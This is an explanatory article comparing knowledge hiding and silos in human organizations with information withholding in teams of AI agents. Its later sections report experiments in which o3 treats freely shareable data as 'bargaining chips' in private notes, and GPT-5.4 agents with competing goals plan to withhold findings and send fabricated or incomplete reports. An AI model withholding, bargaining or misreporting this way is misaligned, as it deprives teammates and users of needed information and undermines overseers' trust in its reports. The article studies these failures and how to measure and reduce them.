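# Information hoarding and silos in human organizations and in teams of AI agents

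## What do hoarding and silos mean for people and for AI agents?

Knowledge hoarding means accumulating knowledge and withholding it when nobody has asked for it. A silo is a unit, such as a department, whose members share a lot of information with each other but little with other units that need it. Both terms come from research on human organizations, where scholars use them and related terms to explain why a firm can fail at something that one of its employees knows how to do. The same question now arises for teams of AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that runs in a loop, uses tools and acts towards a goal. An agent team is a group of agents that work on related tasks and can exchange messages or files.

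In an invented example, an online shop's payment system stalls every Monday night. One engineer, Maria, knows that it stalls because a backup job she set up locks the orders table for eleven minutes. Her team spends three weeks looking for a network fault, and Maria never mentions the backup.

An AI agent could be in her place. A lead agent splits the investigation among four others, and the one that reads the database logs finds the lock. It sends back five lines about the health of the database that don't mention the backup. The lead agent concludes that the network is at fault.

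The outcome is the same in both cases, and so far nothing explains either silence. Organizational researchers have named most of the possible reasons.

### Names for the engineer's silence

If a colleague had asked Maria whether anything runs on the database on Monday nights and she had pretended not to know, that would have been knowledge hiding, which means intentionally withholding or concealing knowledge that another person has requested. Connelly, Zweig and colleagues (2012) established the concept in *Knowledge hiding in organizations* and described three forms of it, including playing dumb, as Maria does in this example. Knowledge hiding happens daily, but in relatively few exchanges. In daily surveys of 36 employees at a Canadian financial firm, just over 10 percent of the recorded knowledge transfers involved hiding, according to Smith School of Business' *Research Brief* on the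 work.

Maria would be hoarding if nobody had asked and she kept quiet because being the only person who can fix Monday nights makes her hard to replace. Silva de Garcia, Oliveira and Brohman (2020) compared definitions from 57 articles for *Knowledge sharing, hiding and hoarding*, and concluded that hoarding differs from hiding mainly in whether someone has asked for the knowledge and how intentional the withholding is. But some of the researchers they review call hoarding deliberate and strategic, while others treat it as less intentional than hiding. Silva de Garcia and colleagues allow that a hoarder may not know that anyone else could use what she has.

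The remaining possibility is plain failure to share, where Maria makes no choice at all. She may not know that payments stall on Mondays, or she may have meant to write the problem up and run out of time. Trusson, Hislop and Doherty (2017), in *The rhetoric of 'knowledge hoarding'*, found mostly collegial sharing among IT service workers, although "best practice" in that trade is based on the assumption that workers are inclined to hoard. The researchers spent 34 days among the workers, watched 20 of them handle incidents, and interviewed 26. This is one study of one occupation, but the occupation is close to Maria's, so the findings are a reason not to presume anything worse of her than a failure to share.

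Territoriality concerns possession. Maria might tell everyone about the lock and still refuse to let anyone else touch the backup job. People behave territorially when they mark, maintain or defend something they feel is theirs, and *Territoriality in Organizations* (Brown, Lawrence and Robinson, 2005) extends the concept from physical spaces to ideas, roles and relationships. The feeling behind this behaviour is psychological ownership, which *Trusted to share or tempted to hoard?* (2025) defines as a sense of "mine" that is psychological rather than legal. The firm owns the backup job, but Maria feels it is hers. *Different types of human–AI interaction and employees' knowledge territorial behavior* (2026) distinguishes marking knowledge as one's own from defending it. Maria marks the script when she puts her name at the top and defends it when she turns away a colleague who wants to edit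 it.

A silo can form even when nobody is reluctant to share information. For example, everyone in the database group may know about the backup, but the payments group may not hear about it because it works in another building, with another manager and another system for reporting faults. Network researchers use the neutral term "cluster" for a group with many ties among its members and few to outsiders. A cluster becomes a silo when outsiders need what its members know and do not get it.

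| | Has anyone asked? | Is it deliberate? | Where is the barrier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge hiding | Yes | Yes | In the person |
| Knowledge hoarding | No | Usually, though researchers disagree | In the person |
| Plain failure to share | Usually not | No | In awareness, time or channels |
| Territoriality | Either way | Usually | In the person's claim to something |
| Silo | Either way | Not necessarily | In the structure between units |

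### How a team of AI agents works

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. On its own, it only produces text. Developers make it an agent by adding software called scaffolding (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*). The model writes a plan and names an action, such as opening a log file. The scaffolding carries out the action and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next step. This repeats until the model finishes.

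All that the agent knows about its current task is in that text, which has a maximum length called the context window. In *How we built our multi-agent research system*, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives a limit of 200,000 tokens, beyond which the system cuts text off. The lead agent therefore saves its plan to an outside memory at the start. If Maria forgets to mention the lock on Monday, she still knows about it on Tuesday, but an agent loses the log lines once they drop out of its context, unless it wrote them to a file.

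Anthropic's system has an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the work, and subagents, which each receive one part and have their own context. A subagent gets instructions, works on its part and returns its findings, usually as a summary. Passing work or findings between agents is called a handoff. Whether agents can communicate in other ways depends on what the developer provides. In the system as Anthropic described it, subagents could not coordinate with each other, and the orchestrator could not steer them once they had started, so they depended heavily on their first instructions. When the orchestrator asked only for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

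Handoffs lose information partly by design. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a customer complains that an order isn't working. One agent reads an order history of more than 2,000 tokens and passes the support agent only the order's status and purchase date, the 50 to 100 tokens it supposedly needs. Anthropic recommends this because irrelevant text in the context can make a model's answers worse. But if the cause of the complaint was in the shipping details, the support agent has no sign that it should ask for them. Several handoffs in a row compound the loss, and Anthropic compares them to a game of telephone.

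The members of an AI team are often copies of one model, so they share everything the model learned in training but not what each has read since the task began. Human colleagues are never in this position. If four copies open different files, only one of them may know about the lock, but any tendency to withhold information would be present in all four.

Those tendencies come partly from reinforcement learning, which many agents go through after they have learned to predict text. The model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can use the score to reward sharing directly. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes agents that each see part of a table of ratings and have to ask each other for the rest. A formula rewards them for providing or requesting information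 that helps a teammate reach the right answer. After training, they shared more of their private information and made better use of what teammates told them. A model that has only been rewarded for finishing its own task may never have learned to share information or use what others share, even if nobody trained it to be secretive.

### Four reasons why the lock goes unreported

The subagent that left the lock out of its report may have been unwilling to mention it, may not have thought to, may have failed to convey it, or may have lacked permission. An investigator can tell these causes apart better with agents than with people, because she can read everything the subagent read and then rerun the same Monday with one thing changed. She has to repeat the rerun many times because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a model can respond differently under identical conditions.

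An agent that *will not share* withholds a fact even though it can see that a teammate needs it and has a channel and permission to send it. The sign is that it receives a clear request and does not fulfil it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests for this with a 20-round game in which ten copies of one model complete tasks using information that other copies hold. The copies can send information without penalty, a public directory lists who holds what, and the instruction is to maximize the revenue of the whole group. The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. A poor result when software sends all the requests points to agents that do not reply properly, while a poor result when software answers all the requests points to agents that ask badly or do not hand in finished work. OpenAI's model o3 reached 95 percent of the best possible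 output when software answered the requests but 15 percent when software sent them, which shows that it could do the task but failed to supply the other copies.

The method does not perfectly isolate unwillingness. In ordinary play, the smaller o3-mini reached half of the maximum output, and its replies came to almost 95 percent of the requests it received. When software made the requests, its output fell to 17 percent. Better requests should not make a merely unwilling agent do worse, so the number of requests may have overwhelmed it. Yadav and colleagues allow for this by writing that such agents "choose not to (or fail to) send information when asked".

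An agent that *does not think to share* a fact will give it as soon as someone asks. Nothing in its instructions connected backups with payments, so the lock did not stand out among thousands of other lines. Asking it directly ("did anything lock the orders table?") or telling it what the orchestrator is trying to find out can test for this. If it then reports the lock, unwillingness was not the problem. People show the same lapse in hidden-profile tasks, where a group can find the right choice only if its members pool facts that each of them holds alone.

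If the agent *cannot get the information across*, it tries to share what it found, but the content is lost. Its report might mention "intermittent contention on orders", which is accurate but useless to a reader who has not seen the logs. Or the system might have no channel to the agent that needs the fact. To find the loss, the investigator compares what the subagent read, what it sent and what ended up in the orchestrator's context. She can also paste the original log lines into that context. If the orchestrator then finds the cause, the handoff was the problem. If it still attributes the problem to the network, it is misusing the information it has, and more sharing would not have helped.

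Finally, the agent *may not share* because its instructions or access settings forbid it to pass on what it finds in the database. Reading the instructions and settings usually shows whether this is the cause, and lifting the restriction for one set of runs confirms it. Research on people counts some refusals of this kind as hiding. Smith School of Business notes that an employee who declines a request may be legally or ethically bound to protect the knowledge. For agents, it is better to separate such refusals from hiding, because an agent that obeys a confidentiality rule is doing what its developer asked.

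### When a human explanation carries over

Suppose the investigator finds that the subagent really does withhold. Organizational research offers plenty of reasons why Maria would, and it is tempting to borrow one. A human mechanism carries over to agents only if three conditions hold:

1. its cause is present in the agents;
2. the same behaviour follows;
3. changing the cause changes the behaviour.

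In the studies by Connelly and colleagues, distrust predicted every form of hiding. To apply this finding to agents, a researcher has to define what distrust means for an agent. It could, for example, be a note in the agent's context that a teammate passed on false figures last week. The researcher then has to test whether agents with that note refuse that teammate more often than agents without it, and whether deleting the note restores the sharing.

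When Yadav and colleagues paid agents a bonus for each piece of information they sent, equal to a tenth of the value of a task, o3's output almost tripled. Its behaviour changed with the incentive, as it might in a firm, so the experiment meets the condition about changing the cause if the cause is the incentive. But it leaves open whether o3 had been withholding information out of self-interest, with anything like an employee's motive. An employee who hoards for bargaining power has something to lose by sharing, whereas o3 had gained nothing by withholding before the bonus. A plain protocol (request what you need, send what others request, submit when ready) also raised o3's output by 83 percent without changing any payoff.

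Similar behaviour and similar words cannot settle that. Models learn from human text, which includes a great deal about secrets and bargains, so a model can produce the language of a motive whether or not anything in it works as that motive does in a person. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a critique of psychological research on language models, uses the term "measurement phantoms" for regularities of language that researchers mistake for psychological traits. Models often fail in ways that people do not, which suggests that they work differently even when they succeed in ways that look human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an output can look intentional even though the mechanism behind it does not support interpreting it as we would if it came from a person.

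Observers can just as easily make the opposite mistake, which the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial, and dismiss a capacity because it doesn't appear in a recognizably human form. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to AI. As a remedy, it borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. A model may be unable to answer in the format that a test of other people's false beliefs requires, yet still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Comparisons can also be unfair if human participants get instructions and practice trials and the model gets neither. Similarly, a subagent that is limited to five lines and isn't told what the orchestrator was looking for has little chance to show whether it can judge what a teammate needs.

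## Why do people refuse to tell colleagues what they know?

Researchers usually attribute knowledge hiding to distrust, bad treatment or competition between colleagues. The evidence is stronger for distrust and bad treatment than for competition, and nearly all of it comes from asking employees about themselves. A field experiment in a call center also suggests that a lot of useful knowledge goes unshared because nobody asks for it.

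### Three ways to refuse

Maria, the engineer whose backup job stalls the payment system, could hide it in two ways besides playing dumb. When a colleague asks what runs on the database on Monday nights, she could mention only a harmless report that runs at midnight. This would be evasive hiding, which means giving wrong, misleading or incomplete information. Or she could say that the security team doesn't let her discuss backup schedules. This would be rationalized hiding, which means declining to answer and giving a reason that may or may not be true.

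Connelly and colleagues identified these forms through three studies with different methods, one of which used the daily surveys at a Canadian financial firm. Distrust predicted every form, but each form also had its own interpersonal and organizational predictors. That is a good reason to study the forms separately, yet researchers often treat hiding as a single behaviour. When Burmeister, Gerpott and Fasbender wrote *Consequences of Knowledge Hiding*, they knew of only one earlier study that had shown meaningful differences between the forms.

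They rank evasive hiding as the most deceptive form and rationalized hiding as the least, since someone who gives a reason may be protecting a client or a trade secret. In an experiment with written scenarios and a field study with two rounds of surveys, playing dumb in particular made people feel guilty and ashamed. Guilt tended to make people help their colleagues more afterwards, while shame made them withdraw. So Maria might play dumb on Monday and be unusually helpful on Wednesday, and a manager who only counts how often she helps would not notice that she had hidden anything.

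Škerlavaj, Černe and Batistič (2023), in *Knowledge Hiding in Organizations: Meta-Analysis 10 Years Later*, pooled 131 studies with 47,348 participants and found that hiding knowledge and sharing it are uncorrelated, so someone who shares a great deal may still hide something a colleague needs.

Škerlavaj and colleagues count distrust and territoriality among the strongest predictors of knowledge hiding, but some of the causes they review involve no ill will towards the person asking. People hide more when they are overloaded or short of time, and burned-out employees may do it because they have no energy left to explain things. Colleagues can easily mistake these refusals for hostile ones.

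### The cycle of distrust

When someone hides knowledge from a coworker, the coworker may hide knowledge in return. Černe, Nerstad and colleagues (2014), in *What Goes Around Comes Around*, call this a "reciprocal distrust loop". In Maria's case, it would start when a colleague finds out that she hid something from him and trusts her less. The next time she needs his help, he withholds it. Maria then becomes less creative, because creative ideas draw on what other people know.

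In a study of 240 employees in 34 groups at two metal-industry companies, those who hid more knowledge were less creative. The link was modest, as one standard deviation more hiding went with about a fifth of a standard deviation less creativity. It was weaker in groups with a mastery climate, where people value learning and cooperation. In the opposite, a performance climate, employees compete and managers compare them with one another.

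A survey like this can't show that retaliation caused the loss, because people with few ideas may guard the ones they have. So Černe and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 132 undergraduates worked in teams on a product idea, in either a mastery or a competitive climate. According to RealKM's *The high cost of hiding knowledge* (2025), the mastery teams' creativity hardly suffered when one member hid knowledge, but in the competitive teams hiding stifled everyone's creativity. The researchers also compared the loop with a rival explanation, in which the hider's own state of mind causes the loss, not colleagues' reactions.

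If the loop works as described, hiding knowledge rarely benefits the person who does it. In Amble's *Knowledge-hoarding is a no-win proposition* (2014), Černe says that people in a competitive workplace have a reason to hide what they know, but their colleagues retaliate, while in a cooperative workplace colleagues forgive them, but they have little to gain. However, Zakariya and Bashir (2021) found that hiding was associated with higher creative performance, which they attributed to envy.

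The loop also depends on the colleague taking offence, which doesn't always happen. Connelly and Zweig (2015), in *How perpetrators and targets construe knowledge hiding in organizations*, found that people hid knowledge even though they expected it to harm the relationship and lead to retaliation. The people they hid it from did not always see any harm or any need to retaliate.

Burmeister and colleagues summarize these results as showing that evasive hiding and playing dumb hurt relationships, but rationalized hiding did not. If Maria tells a colleague "the security team won't let me," he can blame the security team and may even respect her for following the rules. Connelly and Zweig conclude that some kinds of hiding might improve a relationship and break the cycle. This is compatible with the loop in Černe's work if the loop starts only when a colleague believes that someone has deceived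 or slighted him. That seems likely but needs a direct test.

### Competition and hoarding

Competition gives Maria a motive to hide what she knows even if she trusts everyone. If her firm promotes only the best engineer, a colleague who solves the payment problem with her help may get the job she wants. In *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, Drago and Garvey (1998) used survey data from Australian workers and found that where promotion incentives were strong, people put more effort into their own work and less into helping others. Helping covers much more than sharing knowledge, so this is only indirect evidence about hiding. Some of the competitiveness may also come from the person rather than from promotion incentives. *Rivals or allies* links hiding to a personal drive to outperform others and to the feedback people get on their performance.

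Academic geneticists compete to publish first but also expect to get each other's data on request. Campbell, Clarridge and colleagues (2002) surveyed geneticists at 100 American universities for *Data Withholding in Academic Genetics*. Of those who had asked other academics for data or materials behind published work, 47 percent had been refused at least once in the previous three years. Only 12 percent of geneticists admitted to refusing such a request.

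That gap doesn't necessarily mean anyone was dishonest. One person with popular data can turn down many people, and a scientist who sends out many requests is likely to be refused sooner or later. About 10 percent of all requests were refused. Among those who had deliberately withheld data, 80 percent said that producing the material took too much effort, which was the most common reason. 64 percent said they were protecting a student's or junior colleague's ability to publish, and 53 percent said they were protecting their own.

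Hoarding is harder to study than hiding because nobody has asked for the knowledge, so there are no refusals to count. Wiggins and Wang (2025) review earlier work in *Secrets in the shadows* and trace hoarding to self-interest and the fear of losing power. They also note that people who feel shut out by their colleagues may hoard more. *Withholding the Ace* (Evans, Hendron and Oldroyd, 2015) examines how hoarding affects the performance of individuals and units, and distinguishes the hoarding that people report from the hoarding that their coworkers perceive. The two can easily differ. Someone might hoard for years without being noticed and keep her colleagues' goodwill, while a coworker who is merely busy loses that goodwill because people think he is hoarding.

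Withholding knowledge does not always hurt performance. ESF's *Knowledge Digest March 25* (2025) mentions evidence that hiding information can improve sales performance. The review *Knowledge Hiding* describes research in which salespeople who thought their colleagues were hiding knowledge worked harder and performed no worse. Salespeople may be an exception because they can do much of their job alone.

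### How strong is the evidence?

*A meta-analysis of knowledge hiding behavior in organizations* (Shen, Lythreatis and colleagues, 2025) is the largest synthesis of this research. It combines 267 samples from 248 studies, according to ESF. Employees hide more knowledge under destructive leaders and less under leaders who look after them. Narcissistic and manipulative people hide more than average, and agreeable and emotionally stable people hide less.

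In the pooled results of 66 studies with 20,603 participants, knowledge hiding correlates with rudeness at work at 0.57, with abusive supervision at 0.45, and with a sense of being treated fairly at −0.36. It also correlates with task performance at −0.47 and with creativity and innovation at −0.40. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 or −1 means that one perfectly predicts the other. These correlations are medium to large by the usual standards of psychology.

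Competition may lead people to hide what they know, though surprisingly little survey evidence supports this common explanation. The average correlation between perceived competition and hiding is 0.50, but it is based on three studies whose results differ so much that the true figure could be zero or even negative.

All these figures come from field surveys of employees, because the pool excludes experiments. It also includes only studies that explain hiding through social exchange theory, which holds that people repay good treatment with good and harm with harm.

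A deeper problem is that the surveys can't easily separate cause from effect. ESF describes a study in which researchers surveyed 305 ambulance doctors, nurses and drivers in an Eastern European country at a single point in time. They concluded that staff who feel supported by their employer hide less knowledge, and that hiding knowledge is linked to thoughts of leaving. But the answers could look much the same if the wish to leave came first. Someone who has already decided to leave may stop answering colleagues' questions and think less of the employer. The link with rudeness could also run the other way, since colleagues may be rude to Maria because she hides things from them.

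The evidence is weaker still when one person reports both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. An employee in a bad mood may describe her boss as abusive, her colleagues as untrustworthy and herself as unhelpful, and the three answers will correlate even if none of these things causes another. People may also be reluctant to admit deceiving colleagues.

Some surveys ask people to explain their own behaviour. Wiggins and Wang recruited knowledge-management professionals through social media and asked what affects their trust and their decisions to share. They dropped 53 of 338 responses because those respondents gave the same answer to question after question. The remaining 285 people named trust, sincerity and expertise as reasons to share. These answers show what people believe about their motives, but a person who thinks she withholds out of distrust may really be short of time.

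Experiments can provide better evidence of cause because the researcher changes the suspected cause, but the existing ones have limits. The students in the experiment by Černe and colleagues had no careers at stake, and Burmeister and colleagues used a written scenario, which shows how people react to an imagined situation. Batistič and Poell (2022), in *Do HR systems and relational climates affect knowledge hiding?*, combined an experiment with a field study that drew on two sources of data. They found that people hide less knowledge when coworkers support them, and that the strength of this link can depend on the social climate. The research as a whole makes it likely that distrust and bad treatment cause some hiding, but it provides much less evidence about how much hiding would stop if a firm removed them.

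### How much of the silence is refusal?

Research on knowledge hiding leaves out the occasions when nobody asks, which may well do more damage. Suppose a firm has 100 problems that a colleague could solve, and people ask for help with 40 of them. If colleagues hide what they know in a tenth of those 40 cases, roughly the rate in the Canadian surveys, the firm loses 4 answers to hiding and 60 because nobody asked. The number 40 is invented, but at that rate of hiding, people would have to ask about more than 90 of the problems before hiding became the bigger loss. This calculation treats every answer as equally valuable, though people may hide the knowledge that is worth most.

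For an experiment in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020) randomly paired sales agents at a large American call center. Some pairs had short, structured meetings in which the researchers encouraged them to talk about their sales techniques. Other pairs earned a bonus for raising their joint sales, and a third group had both.

Sandvik and colleagues report that workers prompted to seek advice in the meetings raised their sales by more than 15 percent on average, and that the effect lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. The bonus alone raised sales only while it was on offer, and adding it to the meetings made little difference. The researchers conclude that joint incentives were "neither necessary nor sufficient for knowledge transmission".

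If the agents had been determined to guard their techniques, encouraging their partners to ask should have achieved little. The workers who gained most were those with high-performing partners, which suggests that the meetings spread knowledge rather than only raising morale. A boost to morale would not obviously depend on how well the partner sells, and it would be surprising for it to last 20 weeks.

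The agents may not have asked before because they didn't know whom to ask or because setting up a meeting takes some effort, two of the obstacles that the paper discusses, according to Bounds (2020). Putting people in the same room may not overcome these obstacles. In Freeman News' *Is working remotely an obstacle to knowledge exchange?* (2020), Sandvik says that open offices and communal spaces don't always get people to exchange knowledge and that managers have to intervene deliberately.

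The experiment does not rule out that some agents would have hidden what they knew. The meetings may have made refusal awkward as well as making requests easier, because it is harder to play dumb when management has set aside time for the question. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply outside this kind of sales work. Still, the experiment measured the effect of a change, which most research on hiding does not do. Its results also fit what Trusson and colleagues saw among IT workers, who mostly shared willingly. Before concluding that Maria is hiding the backup, a manager should check whether anyone has asked her about it.

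### What this research predicts for AI agents

If AI agents withhold information for the same reasons people do, they should withhold more when their goals compete. Researchers can test this by giving two teams the same job, facts, channels and permissions. One team gets a single score for its joint result. In the other, each agent gets its own score and only the best one wins. Researchers can then count how many clear requests get a full answer. Counting all messages could mislead them, because an agent might send plenty of information and still hold back what a rival needs. If the competing agents answer fewer requests, researchers still have to find out whether those agents are guarding an advantage or just following their instructions as they understand them.

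Agents that remember past dealings will probably retaliate too. A note in an agent's context, like the one about a teammate's false figures, could record that a teammate refused to help. The distrust loop predicts that the agent will turn down that teammate more often than others who ask. If agents resemble the people Connelly and Zweig studied, they will probably retaliate more for a false answer than for a refusal with a good reason. Agents that keep no record of earlier tasks probably won't retaliate for what happened in them.

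Finally, we would expect agents to disguise their refusals more often than they plainly say no, by giving incomplete answers, claiming not to know or citing rules. Researchers can check this more directly in agents than in people, because an agent's context shows whether it had read the answer and whether the rule exists. An incomplete answer may still be just a poor summary, so researchers can also ask the same agent the same question when it has no reason to withhold anything. If it leaves out just as much, it probably wasn't hiding anything the first time.

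## Do AI agents withhold what a teammate needs?

Some AI agents fail to send information that a teammate has asked for, even when they lose nothing by sending it and their instructions are to help the group. Only some of these failures look like refusal. Agents also get more requests than they can handle, leave finished work unsubmitted or never ask for what they need. Withholding is among the rarest types in one large collection of agent failures. The best evidence that agents withhold deliberately comes from two experiments. In one, some agents tried to trade information they could have simply given away, and in the other, agents with competing goals planned to keep quiet.

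### A game where sharing is free

The 20-round game by Yadav and colleagues simulates an office. Its ten agents hold 100 pieces of information between them, such as a department's budget, and each starts with a different set. Each agent has two tasks at a time and gets a new one when it hands one in. Each task needs four particular pieces of information. One task, for example, needs market data on two regions, sales figures for one quarter and an analysis of one group of customers.

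On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and hand in tasks as often as it likes, and it keeps any piece it sends. Handing in a task earns the agent $10,000 in the game's money, while sending information neither earns nor costs it anything. A selfish agent would therefore have no reason to share or to withhold, but an agent that follows its instruction to maximize the group's revenue should make sure its teammates get what they ask for.

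An agent that asks for every piece it needs in one round can have them all by its next turn and hand in both tasks then. Ten agents can therefore finish about 20 tasks every two rounds, or about 200 in a game. Yadav and colleagues wrote a program that plays this way, and it averaged 204 tasks because pieces spread during the game, so agents have to ask for fewer. The table shows each model's output as a percentage of that ceiling, averaged over five games.

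| Model | Ordinary play | Software sends the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

More capable models were not reliably better teammates. The correlation between a model's output and its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, was only 0.16, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Longer games made little difference, and o3 still reached only about a quarter of the ceiling over 30 rounds. DeepSeek-R1 finished no more tasks with 20 agents than with ten, although the ceiling had doubled.

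### Refusal or overload?

When software sends the requests, an agent only has to answer its teammates and submit its tasks. The models o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did badly at this, though all three reached more than 90 percent of the ceiling when software answered the requests instead. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models can play the game but fail to cooperate. In a plain-language summary, they go further and write that many models "refused".

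Overload explains o3-mini's behavior better than refusal does. When software made the requests, o3-mini's output fell by two thirds, although the share of requests it answered fell only from 95 to about 76 percent. The share of tasks it handed in once it had all four pieces fell further, to 61 percent, compared with 95 percent in ordinary play and 100 percent when software answered requests for it. An agent that withholds information to get ahead of its teammates has no reason to leave its own tasks unsubmitted, because it earns money only by handing them in.

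Each round, the software asks every agent that holds a missing piece to send it, so an agent may face a long list of messages before it gets to its own tasks. Some of those messages are duplicates, which makes the answer rate look worse than it is, because once one teammate has sent a piece, the others can ignore the same request without hurting anyone. In one version of the game, DeepSeek-R1 answered 57 percent of requests and still reached 82 percent of the ceiling.

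Other models coped with the automated requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did almost three times as well with them as without. So if o3-mini was overloaded, the limit was specific to that model. Researchers could check for overload by capping the number of requests an agent gets per turn, which should help an overloaded agent recover but not one that is unwilling to share.

The evidence of refusal is stronger for o3, but refusal doesn't explain its whole shortfall either. It answered about 60 percent of requests, whether teammates or software sent them. In both versions it handed in fewer than half of the tasks it could have finished, but it handed in all of them when software answered the requests. When software only sent the requests, agents still had to hand in their own tasks, and o3 failed to hand in some for which it already had everything it needed. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless attribute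 any shortfall in that version to agents withholding, delaying or altering information.

### Bargaining over free information

Each round, the agents also had to explain their strategy in private notes. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first. These phrases appeared in 39 percent of o3's notes and 8 percent of GPT-5-mini's, but in none by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

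In one note, o3 calls a piece with the value 100 "a great bargaining chip", but the value is just the piece's content, like a sales figure, and doesn't affect what a task pays. Another note reads "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need", though an agent keeps any piece it sends. o3 was reasoning like a trader, perhaps partly because it misunderstood what it would lose by sharing. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead wrote about answering requests first "to build goodwill".

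With all this haggling, o3's teams sent about 29 messages for each finished task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's teams sent about 3. Over a whole game, o3's teams sent roughly twice as many messages but finished about a fifth as many tasks.

Matching phrases is a crude way to find motives, since "no reason to withhold" contains the same word as a plan to withhold. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026) used keywords to look for planned deception in a different experiment and got about 94 percent false positives. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may write its reasons to justify a choice it made in some other way. Still, their search found nothing in the notes of two other models, so crude matching is unlikely to account for all of the 39 percent. It is fair to conclude that o3 sometimes made sharing conditional on getting something back, though these data don't show how much that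 reduced output. Explaining why it would bargain with nothing to gain would require knowing what it learned in training.

The notes also support the overload explanation for o3-mini, because only 0.1 percent of its notes contain such phrases. However, o3-mini wrote these notes in games where it finished an average of 27 tasks, compared with 103 in ordinary play, so they may not show how it reasoned in ordinary play.

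### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to the game. Two were mentioned earlier, the explicit protocol (request, send, submit) and the sharing bonus of a tenth of a task's value. The third hides the board that shows how much each agent has earned, but it also removes public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes, so its effects may not come from hiding the board. The table shows the percentage change in finished tasks.

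| Model | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus | Hidden rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83 | +191 | +22 |
| GPT-5-mini | +99 | +74 | +49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78 | +47 | +26 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64 | +20 | +114 |
| o3-mini | +25 | +20 | +29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +21 | +10 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6 | −5 | −15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2 | +1 | 0 |

According to Yadav and colleagues, the protocol helps models that struggle to carry out the work, and the bonus helps models that are unwilling to share. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit this well, because its main problem by their test is cooperation, yet it gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. An agent determined to withhold would need a reason to share, which the protocol doesn't provide. GPT-5-mini may not have concluded from "maximize the group's revenue" that it should answer its teammates.

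Even with the bonus, o3 finished only 100 tasks, about half the ceiling. The share of requests it answered rose from 60 to 69 percent. The share of ready tasks it handed in rose much more, from 45 to 77 percent, although the bonus pays nothing for handing in tasks. Under the protocol, o3 answered a slightly smaller share of requests than before but finished many more tasks. Both remedies seem to have made o3 more willing to share and also helped it organize its work.

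Some of the changes may have done harm. Claude Sonnet 4 finished 15 percent fewer tasks with the rankings hidden, and Yadav and colleagues suggest that good cooperators use public information about progress to coordinate. It also finished 5 percent fewer with the bonus. Both drops could be chance, because its results varied widely from game to game. GPT-4.1-mini improved from 12 tasks to 25 with the rankings hidden, which is still very poor.

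The protocol is the safest choice for a developer because it was the only change that raised every model's average output, and it requires just one short paragraph of instructions.

### Planned silence

The agents in the office game constantly get requests, but those Shi, Zhang and colleagues studied in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* could keep quiet. Four copies of GPT-5.4 share a settlement that uses up food and water over ten rounds. Each sees only what happens in its own region, so it may be the only one that knows about a new food source or a coming threat. Every round, each agent writes a private plan and can send messages. Then it moves, gathers supplies, delivers them to the settlement or stays put. The instructions don't mention honesty, deception or strategy.

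Each agent also had a private one-sentence goal. In 50 games, all four agents had to ensure that the settlement survived. In another 50, each had to end with more resources than anyone else. In the last 50, two agents had to ensure that the settlement survived, one had to end with the most resources, and one had to visit every region. The games produced 6,000 observations, each of one agent in one round.

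A separate language model then compared each plan with what the agent sent. It labelled a round premeditated if the agent had planned to mislead or withhold and then did so. The table uses the detailed results in Shi's thesis.

| Goals | Premeditated rounds | Share of these with no deceptive message | Messages per agent per round | Share of checkable messages that were deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
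| All want survival | 5% | 61% | 0.86 | 29% |
| Mixed | 10% | 85% | 0.74 | 19% |
| All compete | 25% | 93% | 0.41 | 22% |

In most premeditated rounds, the agent planned to withhold something and then stayed silent or sent a true but incomplete report. This withholding occurred in about 23 percent of all rounds in the competing groups and 3 percent in the groups aiming for survival. It is closer to hoarding than to hiding, because the agents kept back their findings without first being asked for them. A developer who only checks messages for false statements would miss nearly all of it. The withholding did limited damage in this game, as the settlement survived in 47 of the 50 competitive games.

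The agents that all wanted the settlement to survive had the highest proportion of deceptive messages. They also sent twice as many messages as competing agents, so they sent about three times as many deceptive messages per round. Their plans rarely mentioned wanting to mislead. Most of the deception was claims about things the agent had not seen. Shi suggests that the model may be filling gaps in its information with plausible content.

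"Deceptive" may be too strong for many of these messages. The researchers compared each message with what the sender had personally observed, so they counted it as fabrication when an agent passed on a teammate's true report about a region it had never visited. Agents that try to help the group probably relay more news, which would raise their fabrication score. Fabrication became more common during the game, rising from 5–15 percent in the first round to 31–41 percent in the last. Shi links this to growing scarcity, but relayed news could also contribute, as could forgetting, since the agents had only summaries of the previous two rounds.

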